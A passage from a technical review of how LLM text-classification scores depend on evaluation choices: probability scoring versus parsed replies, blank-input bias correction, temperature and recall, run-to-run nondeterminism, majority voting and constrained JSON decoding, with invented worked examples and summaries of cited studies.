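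Scoring the probability of each full label and reading the label the model writes give accuracies that differ by 0.001. The prompts led the models to write a label immediately, and few replies were unreadable, so both methods mostly captured the same decision. Cook and Song used only one English prompt for each method and dataset, so the agreement may not hold for prompts that leave the answer format open.

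Length normalization made no difference to mean accuracy here, but when the answer had to be in JSON, it lowered the mean from 0.713 to 0.681. Gemma 4 E4B, one of the smaller models, fell from 0.696 to 0.508. Counting only the branching points brought the mean back to 0.713, which suggests that predictable tokens had distorted the per-token average, as in the business example above.

Replacing the labels with single-token codes, such as the letters A to T for the 20 newsgroups, lowered scores by between 3 and 6 points on average. Evaluators often choose letters because they need only one computing step. Written codes did almost as badly as scored ones, so the loss doesn't come from label scoring. The model has to match each code to its category, and weaker models seem to do this less well. For written answers, the switch lowered the score of Gemma 4 31B by 0.6 points, Qwen3 8B by 8.7 points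 and Llama 3.2 3B by 14.6 points. Using codes therefore widens the measured gap between a large model and a small one, compared with using full labels.

Label scoring was clearly better at ranking answers by confidence, with an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.77, against 0.57 to 0.66 for stated confidence and repeated sampling. For a team that can check only the most doubtful labels by hand, this matters more than a tenth of a point of accuracy. Confidence stated in words had the lowest calibration error in the table, but confidence scores can match accuracy on average and still do a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones.

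The strongest open models performed about as well as Jev 1.13.0, a commercial classifier that returns a probability for each label. Gemma 4 31B reached an accuracy of about 0.80 with either method, and Jev reached 0.788. Qwen 3.5 9B matched Jev's AUROC of 0.80.

### Label bias and the blank-input correction

Reading the written reply doesn't remove a model's bias towards certain labels. In *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, Li, Zhao and Scarton (2024) changed only the label words in prompts for stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text supports or opposes a claim. They used greedy decoding and took the reply as the label. On all nine datasets, macro-F1 differed by more than 0.1 between the best and worst label words. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B's macro-F1 ranged from 0.300 to 0.898. With the labels "support", "deny" and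 "neither", Flan-T5 tended to answer "support" every time, which would put recall near 100% for that class and near zero for the other two. More than 95% of replies were valid labels, so parse failures can't account for most of these effects.

Option letters also introduce biases. *ABCD* tested models on 1,000 questions made of random words, where guessing gives 25%. With five worked examples in the prompt, some models scored over 95% by copying patterns in the examples' answers. When the researchers replaced the letters with dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, several models fell to near chance. On real benchmarks, the same change cut the variance across option orders to about a third of its original value.

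Label scoring allows a correction that written answers don't. The program runs the prompt with a blank in place of the text and records the probability of each label. It then divides each label's score for a real text by its score for the blank. In Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's version,

corrected(y) = P(y | π(x))^(1/n) / b(y)

where b(y) is the average score of the label over five empty or meaningless inputs, such as "N/A" and "Lorem ipsum". The exponent 1/n is length normalization applied to the probability instead of its logarithm.

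The correction raises recall for one class and lowers it for another. Suppose a model labels posts as hate or neutral, each a single token, and its probabilities for a blank post are 0.20 for hate and 0.80 for neutral. Before the correction, the model labels a post with probabilities of 0.35 for hate and 0.65 for neutral as neutral. The correction divides these by the blank-post probabilities, which gives 0.35/0.20 = 1.75 for hate and 0.65/0.80 = 0.81 for neutral, so the label changes to hate. When the two label probabilities sum to one, as they do here, the correction is equivalent to lowering the threshold for hate from 0.50 to 0.20.

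In an invented set of 100 posts, the probability of hate might be distributed like this:

| | Above 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.50 | Below 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hateful posts | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 80 neutral posts | 4 | 10 | 66 |

The correction moves the middle column from neutral to hate without changing how the model ranks the posts. Recall rises from 60% to 90% for hate and falls from 95% to 82.5% for neutral. Precision for hate falls from 75% to 56%, and accuracy falls from 88% to 84%.

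The method assumes that a blank input should favour no label. That is reasonable for news topics but doubtful for hate speech, because an empty post is neutral. The correction may therefore remove some bias towards the neutral label that was justified. Setting a threshold instead avoids this assumption but requires a separate set of labelled posts.

Results are mixed even on ordinary topics. With Llama 3.1 8B and five worked examples, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's correction raised average macro-F1 over eight datasets from 54.2 to 63.5, but lowered the score on AG News from 83.8 to 78.0. An older form without length normalization averaged only 15.4, because dividing by the blank score penalized short labels so heavily that long ones scored highest regardless of the text.

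In zero-shot tests, their version also beat the alternatives on most datasets. But their prompts didn't list the labels, so the models had to infer which categories existed. They attribute the loss on AG News to the worked examples, which already included every label. A zero-shot prompt that lists all the labels, like Cook and Song's, may leave similarly little to correct.

### When the two scores can be compared

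Scores from probabilities and from text are comparable if the model was about to write a label where the program read the probabilities, and if both methods use the same label names and visible options and give the model the same opportunity to reason. Option mass tests the first condition. A more direct test is to run both methods on a few hundred items and count, for each class, how often they choose different labels.

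Huang, Lin and Lin (2026) score 29 models both ways on *TCMQA*, a benchmark of questions on traditional Chinese medicine. They generate up to 16 tokens per question, then take one answer from the text and another from the first token's probabilities. If a model scores much higher by probability, they attribute the gap to a formatting failure rather than a lack of knowledge. That interpretation depends on their text parser, which collects every letter from A to E in the reply and so, as described, would read "Answer: C" as a choice of both A and C. First-token scoring is also limited on this benchmark because it returns only one letter, and 2,386 of the questions have several correct ones.

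Label scoring also assigns a label to items that the model would have refused to classify in text, so any comparison with a strict text score should include the text method's coverage. In the earlier example, where the model refused 40 of 100 hateful posts, label scoring could have counted some or all of those 40 as correct.

Many hosted models can be scored only by reading their text. Berriche and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 out of their comparison because the interfaces they used didn't provide the necessary probabilities. Other interfaces return probabilities only for the most probable tokens, typically the top 20, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. That may be enough for four option letters but not for 151 labels of several tokens each.

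A table that scores open models by probability and hosted models by text therefore changes both the model and the scoring method. On RedSage-Bench, a hosted model with a text score of 70% would trail Gemma 4 by 17 points or lead it by 24, depending on which of Gemma's two scores the table used. Scoring every model by its text is slower and needs a parser, but only this method can cover them all.

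## What does lowering the temperature do to accuracy and recall?

Unlike label scoring, generating text involves a random draw unless the decoder is greedy. Lowering the temperature raises accuracy if the model's most probable label is usually right. It also lowers recall for any class that the model tends to rank second, to zero in the extreme case. Most experiments with recent models and short answers have found only small changes in accuracy, but recall can change even when accuracy doesn't.

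### The formula

If a token has probability p(k) at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

p_T(k) = p(k)^(1/T) / Σ_j p(j)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, and a temperature of 2 takes its square root. Dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one again. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, write the same rule in terms of logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. In that form, the decoder divides every logit by T before the conversion. The formula has no value at T = 0, so programs treat a setting of zero as an instruction to decode greedily.

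Lowering the temperature widens the ratios between token probabilities but doesn't change their order. If two labels have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, the ratio is 2.3 to 1. It becomes 5.4 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5 and 69 to 1 at 0.2.

### Accuracy when the first choice is usually right

In an invented example, a task has two single-token labels, and the model assigns all its probability to them. It gives the right label a probability of 0.7 on 80% of the items and 0.4 on the other 20%. Expected accuracy at temperature 1 is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64%. The formula gives the other rows.

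| Temperature | Chance of being right on the 80% | Chance of being right on the 20% | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 45% | 57% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 31% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 12% | 81% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Lowering the temperature raises the same model's score from 64% to 80%. Most of the gain comes from items where the model already gave the right label the highest probability but sampling sometimes picked another. The best temperature here is about 0.2 rather than zero, because at that setting the model gets almost all of these items right and still gets about one in eight of the others right by chance.

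Real questions show both kinds of curve. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) tested four models on programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions about what other people believe, typically drawing 1,500 replies per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate either started at 100% under greedy decoding and fell as the temperature rose, or started at zero, climbed to a peak and then fell. The success rate on the invented 0.4 items approaches 50% without peaking, because there are only two tokens to choose from. With a real vocabulary, it eventually falls because the model increasingly samples from thousands of irrelevant tokens.

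### Recall for a class the model ranks second

Suppose 20 of 100 posts are hateful and the other 80 are neutral. The model gives "hate" a probability of 0.4 for each hateful post and 0.1 for each neutral post. The table shows the average result of many runs.

| Temperature | Hateful posts found | Neutral posts labelled hate | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 40% | 50% | 80% |
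| 0.5 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0% | – | 80% |

Switching from temperature 1 to greedy decoding leaves accuracy unchanged but lowers recall from 40% to 0%. An evaluator who chose the temperature by accuracy alone could end up with a setting that never flags a hateful post.

Sampling is still a poor way to get that recall back, because it finds a random 8 of the 20 hateful posts and wrongly flags 8 neutral ones. A program that labelled a post as hateful whenever the model's probability exceeded 0.3 would find all 20 with no false alarms, because the probabilities in this example separate the two groups perfectly. Both decoding methods do worse because their implicit threshold is 0.5, though sampling applies it less strictly than greedy decoding does.

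If the model assigned a probability of 0.6 to "hate" for every hateful post, the effect would reverse, and recall would be 60% at temperature 1 and 100% under greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature makes the model's most likely label even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. Recall therefore tends to rise for classes that the model gives high probability and fall for those it gives low probability. In many applications, the class given low probability is the rare one that matters.

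### Labels of several tokens

The decoder applies the formula to one token at a time rather than to whole labels, and the results can differ. In the earlier film-review example, greedy decoding writes "very" (0.40, split equally between two labels), although "neutral" (0.35) is the most probable whole label. If the remaining 0.25 is split equally between "positive" and "negative", each has a probability of 0.125.

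A decoder at temperature 0.5 squares and rescales the first-token probabilities, which gives "very" 51% and "neutral" 39%. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the five whole labels instead would raise "neutral" to 52%. As the decoder's temperature falls further, "neutral" disappears from the replies.

Greedy decoding can be wrong on an item that the model usually gets right when it samples. Orly and colleagues found a common group of questions on which greedy decoding failed but the success rate peaked at a fairly high level just above temperature zero. A little randomness was enough for the model to avoid the one wrong sequence that greedy decoding followed.

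### Unreadable replies and spread between runs

Temperature also changes how many replies a parser can read. Suppose a valid label has a probability of 0.90 and the remaining 0.10 is spread evenly over 10,000 tokens that don't begin any label. At temperature 1, 10% of replies start with one of those tokens. The share rises to 43% at 1.2 and 83% at 1.5, because a higher temperature makes each of the thousands of unlikely tokens more probable. At 0.5, it falls to about one in a million.

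Accuracy can therefore collapse above temperature 1 even if the model's ranking of the labels is sound. Renze and Guven found that GPT-3.5's text became incoherent beyond that point, and its accuracy on a 100-question exam reached zero at about 1.6. Li and colleagues tested label words for stance detection and found that Flan-T5 began to write replies unrelated to stance above temperature 1. They compared sampling with greedy decoding for 31 sets of label words on one dataset. Sampling lowered Flan-T5's macro-F1 by at most 0.049 at temperature 0.2, 0.189 at 1.0 and 0.428 at 1.4. Llama 3's largest fall at 1.4 was 0.104. These figures overstate the typical loss because they are the worst of 31 results, but the difference between the two models is clear.

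Third, lowering the temperature reduces the variation between runs. If the invented two-label task had 200 items, accuracy at temperature 1 would have a mean of 64% and a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The standard deviation would fall to 1.3 points at temperature 0.2 and to zero under ideal greedy decoding. A single run at temperature 1 can therefore make one model look several points better than another by chance. Greedy decoding removes this source of error, but the score still depends on which 200 items the evaluator picked.

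Researchers can check stored replies to see whether lowering the temperature changed coverage, and repeat runs to measure the spread in scores. Only the difference in average score that remains after accounting for both comes from the choice of label.

### Why early studies disagreed

Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation*, reported one of the largest gains from a lower temperature. They used the public chat site HuggingChat to have a version of LLaMA-1, an early open model, label tweets and news articles for eleven tasks, twice at the default temperature of 0.9 and twice at 0.2. At 0.2, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 70.7% on stance towards a US law about online platforms, and from 56.6% to 72.3% on whether news articles were relevant to content moderation. Accuracy fell on one task, judging the relevance of tweets.

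Renze and Guven found that average accuracy did not change significantly between temperatures of 0 and 1 for any of the nine models they tested on a 100-question multiple-choice exam. The result was the same for GPT-3.5 on a 1,000-question exam. They asked each question ten times at every temperature. Each prompt included one worked example, so the task was not zero-shot.

Agreement between runs explains much of the difference. Alizadeh and colleagues' two LLaMA-1 runs gave the same label to 46.7% of texts on average at temperature 0.9, and to 84.8% at 0.2. For GPT-3.5, agreement was 91.7% at temperature 1 and 97.6% at 0.2. These figures limit how much lowering the temperature can change accuracy. The chance that two independent draws agree on an item is the sum of the squared label probabilities, which is never more than the probability of the most likely label. If two runs agree on 91.7%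 of texts, the most likely label must therefore have an average probability of at least 91.7%. Always choosing it would change at most 8.3% of the labels, so accuracy could move by no more than 8.3 points. For LLaMA-1 at 0.9, the limit is 53 points.

The bound applies exactly to greedy decoding only when labels are single tokens, but evaluators can still use it to check whether lowering the temperature could change the scores. The check requires two runs at the default temperature and no reference labels.

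LLaMA-1's gain at a temperature of 0.2 may also have come partly from writing more replies that could be read as labels. Accuracy and agreement alone can't distinguish this from choosing better labels. Renze and Guven found a clear case of formatting failure in Llama 2 7B, which gave wrongly formatted answers 39% of the time and scored no better than guessing.

A stable average can also hide large changes in individual answers. Two of Renze and Guven's ten exams, one on legal reasoning and one on mathematics, did show significant differences between temperatures. The model got each question either always right or always wrong at temperature 0, and gave mixed answers at higher temperatures. The gains on some questions roughly cancelled the losses on others. They may not cancel within each class, so a class's recall can change even when overall accuracy stays flat.

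### Studies that report recall

In *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked twelve open models why one scientific paper cites another, for instance for background or for a method. They tested temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 and several prompt designs. Temperature was not significantly associated with the score, but the wording of the question, the system prompt and the number of worked examples were.

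The detailed results cover the 20 best configurations on each of two datasets, all with worked examples in the prompt. On the larger dataset, which has three classes, the best prompt for Qwen 2.5 14B gave an average recall between 78.6% and 78.9% at all four temperatures. The smaller dataset has six classes, and its accuracy figures are consistent with a test set of only 139 items. With the same model and prompt, accuracy on this dataset was 65.5% at temperatures of both 0 and 0.5, but average recall fell from 64.5% to 61.8% because a few of the correct predictions shifted between classes of different sizes. With so few items, the difference may well be due to chance, but it shows that equal accuracy doesn't imply equal recall in practice either.

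Karimi-Malekabadi, Razavi and Powers (2025), in *Scaling Item-to-Standard Alignment with Large Language Models*, found a larger effect in the opposite direction from most other studies. They had GPT-4o mini decide, without worked examples, whether a school test question matched the skill it was supposed to test. Mismatches were the positive class and made up three quarters of the question-skill pairs.

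| Grade 2 subject | Temperature | Accuracy | Recall for mismatches | Recall for matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 91% | 89% | 98% |
| Mathematics | 0 | 84% | 80% | 95% |
| Reading | 1 | 83% | 81% | 90% |
| Reading | 0 | 84% | 82% | 90% |

The researchers ran each condition five times, and the standard deviation of F1 was at most 0.7 points, so random draws can't account for the nine-point difference in recall in mathematics. They suggest that more variability helps the model capture nuances in mathematical content.

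Sampling a one-word label could hardly produce the reported recall of 89%. Greedy decoding missed 20% of the mismatches. It misses a mismatch only if the model gives the right label a probability below one half, so sampling at temperature 1 would find each of those mismatches less than half the time. That would keep recall below 90% even if sampling never lost a mismatch that greedy decoding had found. To reach 89%, the right label's probability would have to be just under one half for almost every mismatch that greedy decoding missed and close to one for almost every mismatch it found.

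Something else probably contributed. In these preliminary runs, the researchers also asked for a brief rationale. If the model wrote it before the label, temperature could have changed the reasoning as well as the choice of label. The hosted service may also have changed between the two conditions. Either way, the result doesn't support raising the temperature for one-word answers, and the reading questions showed no benefit.

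When a model reasons before giving a label, temperature can shift the balance between classes by changing that reasoning. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), two Llama models debated whether a document was relevant to a search query. Recall for relevant documents was 98.4% at temperature 0 but 92.7% and 91.9% at higher settings, while recall for irrelevant ones rose from 91.9% to about 93.4%. The paper attributes this shift to more conservative final decisions, caused by longer and less focused debates at higher temperatures.

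### Newer models and short answers

Recent comparisons mostly find that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 has little effect. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5 397B on collections of social-media posts at temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0, and all three models' results were stable. *GYROval* (2026) gave eleven models forced-choice questions about cultural values and found no significant change in any of them between temperature 0 and the settings that vendors recommend. Those questions have no correct answers, so the result shows that the models' choices were stable but doesn't measure accuracy.

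Experiments outside classification also found that temperature had little effect. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asked four recent open models 1,094 factual questions at temperatures 0 and 1, with all other settings fixed. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared four temperatures in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the highest accuracy in 60% of them, compared with about 25% expected if temperature made no difference. The advantage is real, but a model's accuracy rarely varied by more than three points across temperatures, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70 points.

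A higher temperature can do more harm to longer answers, because one bad token can spoil everything after it. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on mechanical engineering tasks at twelve temperatures between 0 and 1. Two Gemma 4 models were almost insensitive to the setting, but the other four did worse as the temperature rose when they answered without reasoning. A temperature that is harmless for one model may therefore lower another model's scores.

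### Reasoning models

When a model reasons before it answers, most of the randomness enters before the label. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured this by having Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, write out its reasoning on 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions, with 64 sampled replies per question. Among the replies that disagreed with the model's most common answer, the chosen option letter was, in the median case, more than 700 million times as probable as the next. Lowering the temperature for that one token would change nothing, because the reasoning had already settled the answer.

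*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) states that low temperatures increase the risk of loops in which a reasoning model repeats nearly the same thoughts, and that providers usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1. A looping model may hit its token limit before it states a label, so a low temperature can cause parse failures in reasoning models, although it prevents them in models that answer directly.

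*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3 32B on reasoning tasks other than classification, after compressing the model's weights to two bits each. Under greedy decoding, 28.8% of replies looped and 26.2% reached the token limit. A temperature of 0.6 reduced both problems and raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model compressed in the same way stayed at 16–17%, because almost every reply looped or ran out of tokens. Such heavy compression damages a model, so the gain from a higher temperature may be much smaller for an intact one.

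Some temperatures are reported as best on the basis of very small differences in accuracy. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes moderate temperatures as best for a reasoning model on mathematics problems, with accuracies of 31.4% at temperature 0, 32.1% at 0.4 and 0.7, and 29.5% at 1.0. Each figure comes from 156 trials, so the model gave only one more correct answer at 0.4 than at 0.

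Evaluators can't always choose the temperature. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, found that some reasoning models don't accept temperature 0 when reasoning is on. For these models, its program leaves the setting out of the request, so the provider's default applies. The results still appear under temperature 0, marked with an asterisk. Without the asterisk, readers would assume that all the models in the column ran at the same temperature, when some had sampled and others had not.

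### Why repeated runs at temperature 0 still differ

Greedy decoding uses no random sampling, yet the same prompt can produce different replies. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this to arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

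A server usually processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the order in which its software adds numbers depends on the batch size. A classification request can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on how many other requests are in the batch. The difference is tiny, but it can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and all later tokens then depend on that choice.

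Hardware and the software that runs on it also cause variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that some graphics-processor programs run faster by not keeping a fixed order of operations. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that outputs differed between exact repeats at temperature 0. It also cites work in which locally run models gave repeatable output once the researchers fixed the batch size and decoding settings, while hosted services often added variation that users couldn't control. A provider can change its servers or software without changing the model's name.

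*Stochastic CHAOS* cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages across repeated runs at temperature 0. *M-GATE* also cites Atil and colleagues, but describes the usual variation as a few points and says it is largest for reasoning models, where an early difference can grow over a long chain of thought. The larger figure probably reflects extreme gaps between the best and worst runs rather than typical ones.

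For one-word labels, the variation can be much smaller. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues found standard deviations for F1 of 0.3 to 0.7 points across all their conditions, including those at temperature 0. Their hosted model's scores therefore varied between runs even at that setting, but far too little to matter for most comparisons.

Random sampling affects recall for a rare class more than it affects overall accuracy. Suppose the model is almost tied on 10 of the 50 business articles in the earlier feed of 1,000. If it has an even chance of labeling each of the 10 correctly, the number it gets right has a standard deviation of 1.6, which is 0.16 percentage points of accuracy but 3.2 points of recall for business.

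An evaluator with an open model can avoid most of this variation. Cook and Song processed one item at a time so that batching would not affect their results, though they used four types of graphics processor and warn that small differences could remain. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes software that fixes the order of addition regardless of batch size and produces identical output every time. This makes results reproducible, but when two labels are almost tied, the model will make the same arbitrary choice in every run.

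### Majority voting over samples

Instead of lowering the temperature, an evaluator can sample several replies and take the most common label. In the invented two-label task, accuracy is 64% with one reply at temperature 1, 70% with a vote over three replies, 79% with eleven, and 80% with a very large number, the same as greedy decoding. Like a low temperature, voting amplifies the model's preferred label and reduces recall. If a class always gets a probability of 0.4, its recall falls from 40% with one reply to 35% with three and 25% with eleven.

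For single-token labels, temperature never changes which label is most probable, so it hardly matters if the vote is large enough. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) used voting to detect contradictions in documents and found about the same classification performance at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0. The ten-sample vote in Cook and Song's comparison likewise scored no better than greedy decoding.

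Voting can do better than greedy decoding when the model reasons first, because different chains of reasoning can lead to different labels and the greedy chain may not be typical. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models judge whether summaries agreed with their source articles. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for the two classes.

| Model | One sampled run (mean ± standard deviation) | Vote over three runs | No sampling |
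|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 ± 2.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 69.8 ± 0.5 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance. Compared with an average sampled run, the loss is at most 0.7 points and never exceeds one standard deviation, so that part of the evidence is weak. The gain from voting is larger, at 1.2 to 2.5 points. A leaderboard that used voting for only some models would give those models an advantage of that size.

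Voting can raise overall accuracy even when it makes a correct answer less likely on most questions. In Bahuguna's experiment, a vote over 64 replies raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama 3 8B, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose because the losses were small and the gains, though on fewer questions, were large. For example, if a model picks the right option 15% of the time and one wrong option 50% of the time, voting removes the occasional correct answer and lowers accuracy on that question by 15 points. If the right option is the most frequent at 40%, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points.

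These were small models answering very hard questions, and Llama barely beat the 25% expected from guessing. On an easier classification task, the most common label would be right more often, so fewer items would score worse at a lower temperature. The same imbalance could still appear within a class that the model usually mislabels, even if the overall score improves.

A strong majority among repeated samples is also weak evidence that the label is right. In the group of questions where Llama's replies agreed most, its most common answer was correct only 28.6% of the time. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) took votes over differently worded prompts instead of repeated samples. With ten prompts, the labels became highly consistent, but the paper warns that voting can reinforce consistent mistakes.

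Finally, voting can hide parse failures. Both Bahuguna and Cook and Song drop unreadable replies before counting, so an item gets a label as long as one of its replies is readable. This is much like retrying until a valid label appears. If each reply had an independent 30% chance of being unreadable, a ten-reply vote would leave fewer than one item in 100,000 without a label, and coverage after the vote would look almost perfect.

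## Does forcing the answer into a fixed format raise or lower the score?

An evaluator can prevent parse failures by restricting the model's output to the permitted answers. If the parser accepts only exact labels, this restriction raises the score or leaves it unchanged. If the parser already reads free replies well, the restriction makes almost no difference for strong models on ordinary classification tasks, but it can lower a very small model's score by ten points. On tasks that need reasoning, merely asking for a format can lower accuracy.

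### Asking, blocking malformed text and blocking wrong labels

Suppose a bank sorts messages into "refund", "card" and "transfer", and its software requires JSON such as {"label": "refund"}. A format instruction specifies this format in the prompt but doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

Constrained decoding limits what a model can output by blocking tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) distinguish two versions in *Constrained Decoding*. A format constraint blocks only tokens that would break the JSON, while a validity constraint also blocks answers the task doesn't allow, such as labels outside the set.

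| | The label is refund | {"label": "money back"} | {"label": "card"} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format instruction | possible | possible | possible |
| Format constraint | impossible | possible | possible |
| Validity constraint | impossible | impossible | possible |

All three kinds of JSON output still allow the wrong label "card" when the right answer is "refund". If a methods section mentions only "JSON output", readers can't tell which one was used, and each has a different expected coverage.

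The token limit can cut off a reply before the closing brace, even with a format constraint. Nguyen and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 2B on school mathematics problems with a format constraint and a limit of 600 tokens for reasoning, and it produced readable JSON for only 88.4% of them. One-word labels rarely reach the limit.

### How blocking changes the probabilities

At each step, the decoder sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others so that they sum to one. For a permitted token tᵢ,

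P_C(tᵢ | π(x), t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) = P(tᵢ | π(x), t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) / Zᵢ

where Zᵢ is the total probability that the model gave to all permitted tokens at that step. If the permitted tokens had a total of 0.30, the decoder divides each by 0.30.

Rescaling token probabilities one step at a time can favour a label with a low overall probability. Suppose the only labels are "refund" and "card arrival". The model gives "card" a probability of 0.30 as the first token and "refund" 0.20. After "card", the unconstrained model would almost always write "payment", and "arrival" has a probability of only 0.10. The full label "card arrival" therefore has a probability of 0.03, but rescaling favours it over "refund" because "arrival" is the only continuation allowed after "card" and its probability is raised to 1.

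| | Probability in free text | Share if rescaled as whole labels | Probability with step-by-step rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.20 | 87% | 40% |
| card arrival | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 | 13% | 60% |

The decoder chooses "card" before it reaches the step where "payment" is forbidden. At that step, "arrival" is the only allowed continuation, so its probability becomes 1. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this kind of decoding myopic and cites several methods for approximating the whole-label probabilities instead.

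With a short list of labels, label scoring can calculate those probabilities exactly instead of approximating them. In Cook and Song's comparison, greedy constrained decoding and scoring by total probability both had a mean accuracy of 0.723 over nine models, so the distortion had little effect on average accuracy.

### The dispute of 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to the idea that fixed formats could lower scores with their paper *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They tested five models, all now old, with nine prompt variants per format. On one task, joining the last letters of four names, Llama 3 8B got 70.1% right in free text and 28.0% when the prompt asked for JSON. They concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning, stricter ones generally more so.

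The classification results were different. The table gives accuracy for free-text answers, JSON answers requested in the prompt, and answers produced in "JSON mode", a setting some model providers offer. In DDXPlus, the model chooses one of 49 diseases. In Sports, it judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible. In Task 280, it identifies a type of stereotype, and in MultiFin, it chooses one of five financial topics.

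| Model | DDXPlus | Sports | Task 280 | MultiFin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 / 60.3 / 84.9 | 79.9 / 78.9 / 77.8 | 68.6 / 70.3 / 67.2 | 63.5 / 65.2 / 66.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 / 55.5 / 51.9 | 67.2 / 80.0 / 76.8 | 72.7 / 70.6 / 78.1 | 63.0 / 64.0 / 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.0 / 23.4 / 22.6 | 69.5 / 73.4 / 72.1 | 65.3 / 39.5 / 74.6 | 60.3 / 57.7 / 54.8 |

JSON mode scored higher than free text in nine of the twelve comparisons. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode narrowed the range of possible answers, while free text contained distractions that led to parsing errors. The claim about parsing errors is plausible, because they used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the answers, and a free-text diagnosis may name several diseases. The claim about narrowing is harder to accept as stated, because they describe JSON mode as ensuring valid JSON, which can contain any disease.

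Such comparisons can also be unstable. On Task 280, Llama averaged 39.5% when asked for JSON, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points across the prompts, so slight changes in wording mattered about as much as the format did. Parse failures can't explain this spread, because they affected only 1.6% of those replies.

Parsing failures do explain one of the study's largest drops. Claude 3 Haiku scored 52.0% on DDXPlus in JSON but 6.9% in YAML, another data format, where the parser could not read 86.7% of the replies. Among the 13.3% it could read, accuracy was about 52% (6.9 / 13.3), the same as in JSON, so the model apparently diagnosed the patients equally well in both formats.

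Later that year, Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that makes constrained decoding software. He found that the study's free-text and JSON-mode prompts were not equivalent. One JSON-mode prompt told Llama 3 8B to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields to fill in. He also objected that JSON mode comes from fine-tuning and doesn't guarantee valid output, so it isn't a real test of constrained decoding.

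Kurt then ran the last-letter task with the same JSON prompt for both conditions. On 150 questions, Llama 3 8B scored 73% when it wrote freely and 77% under a constraint, a difference of about six answers. This result is weak evidence that constraints help, but good evidence that they needn't cause a collapse like the one Tam and colleagues reported. Kurt's prompt included a worked example, and his constraint required a four-letter answer, so the experiment tested more than JSON syntax.

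Parsing had a larger effect in his reply, moving the score by up to 26 points, compared with four for the constraint. When he rescored one set of stored free-text answers from the original study, a strict search pattern gave 35%, the Claude extractor 57% and a more flexible set of patterns 61%. He wrote the flexible patterns after seeing which answers the strict one had missed, which probably inflated their score.

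*Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), a follow-up by an outside developer, accepted that the original study had major flaws, including poor prompts and unfair comparisons. As its title indicates, it still maintained that structured output can hurt performance.

### How much of the loss comes from the prompt?

Lee and colleagues separated the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, multiple-choice graduate science questions and multiple-choice logic puzzles. Each model answered in free text, then with a prompt requesting JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and then with the same prompt plus constrained decoding.

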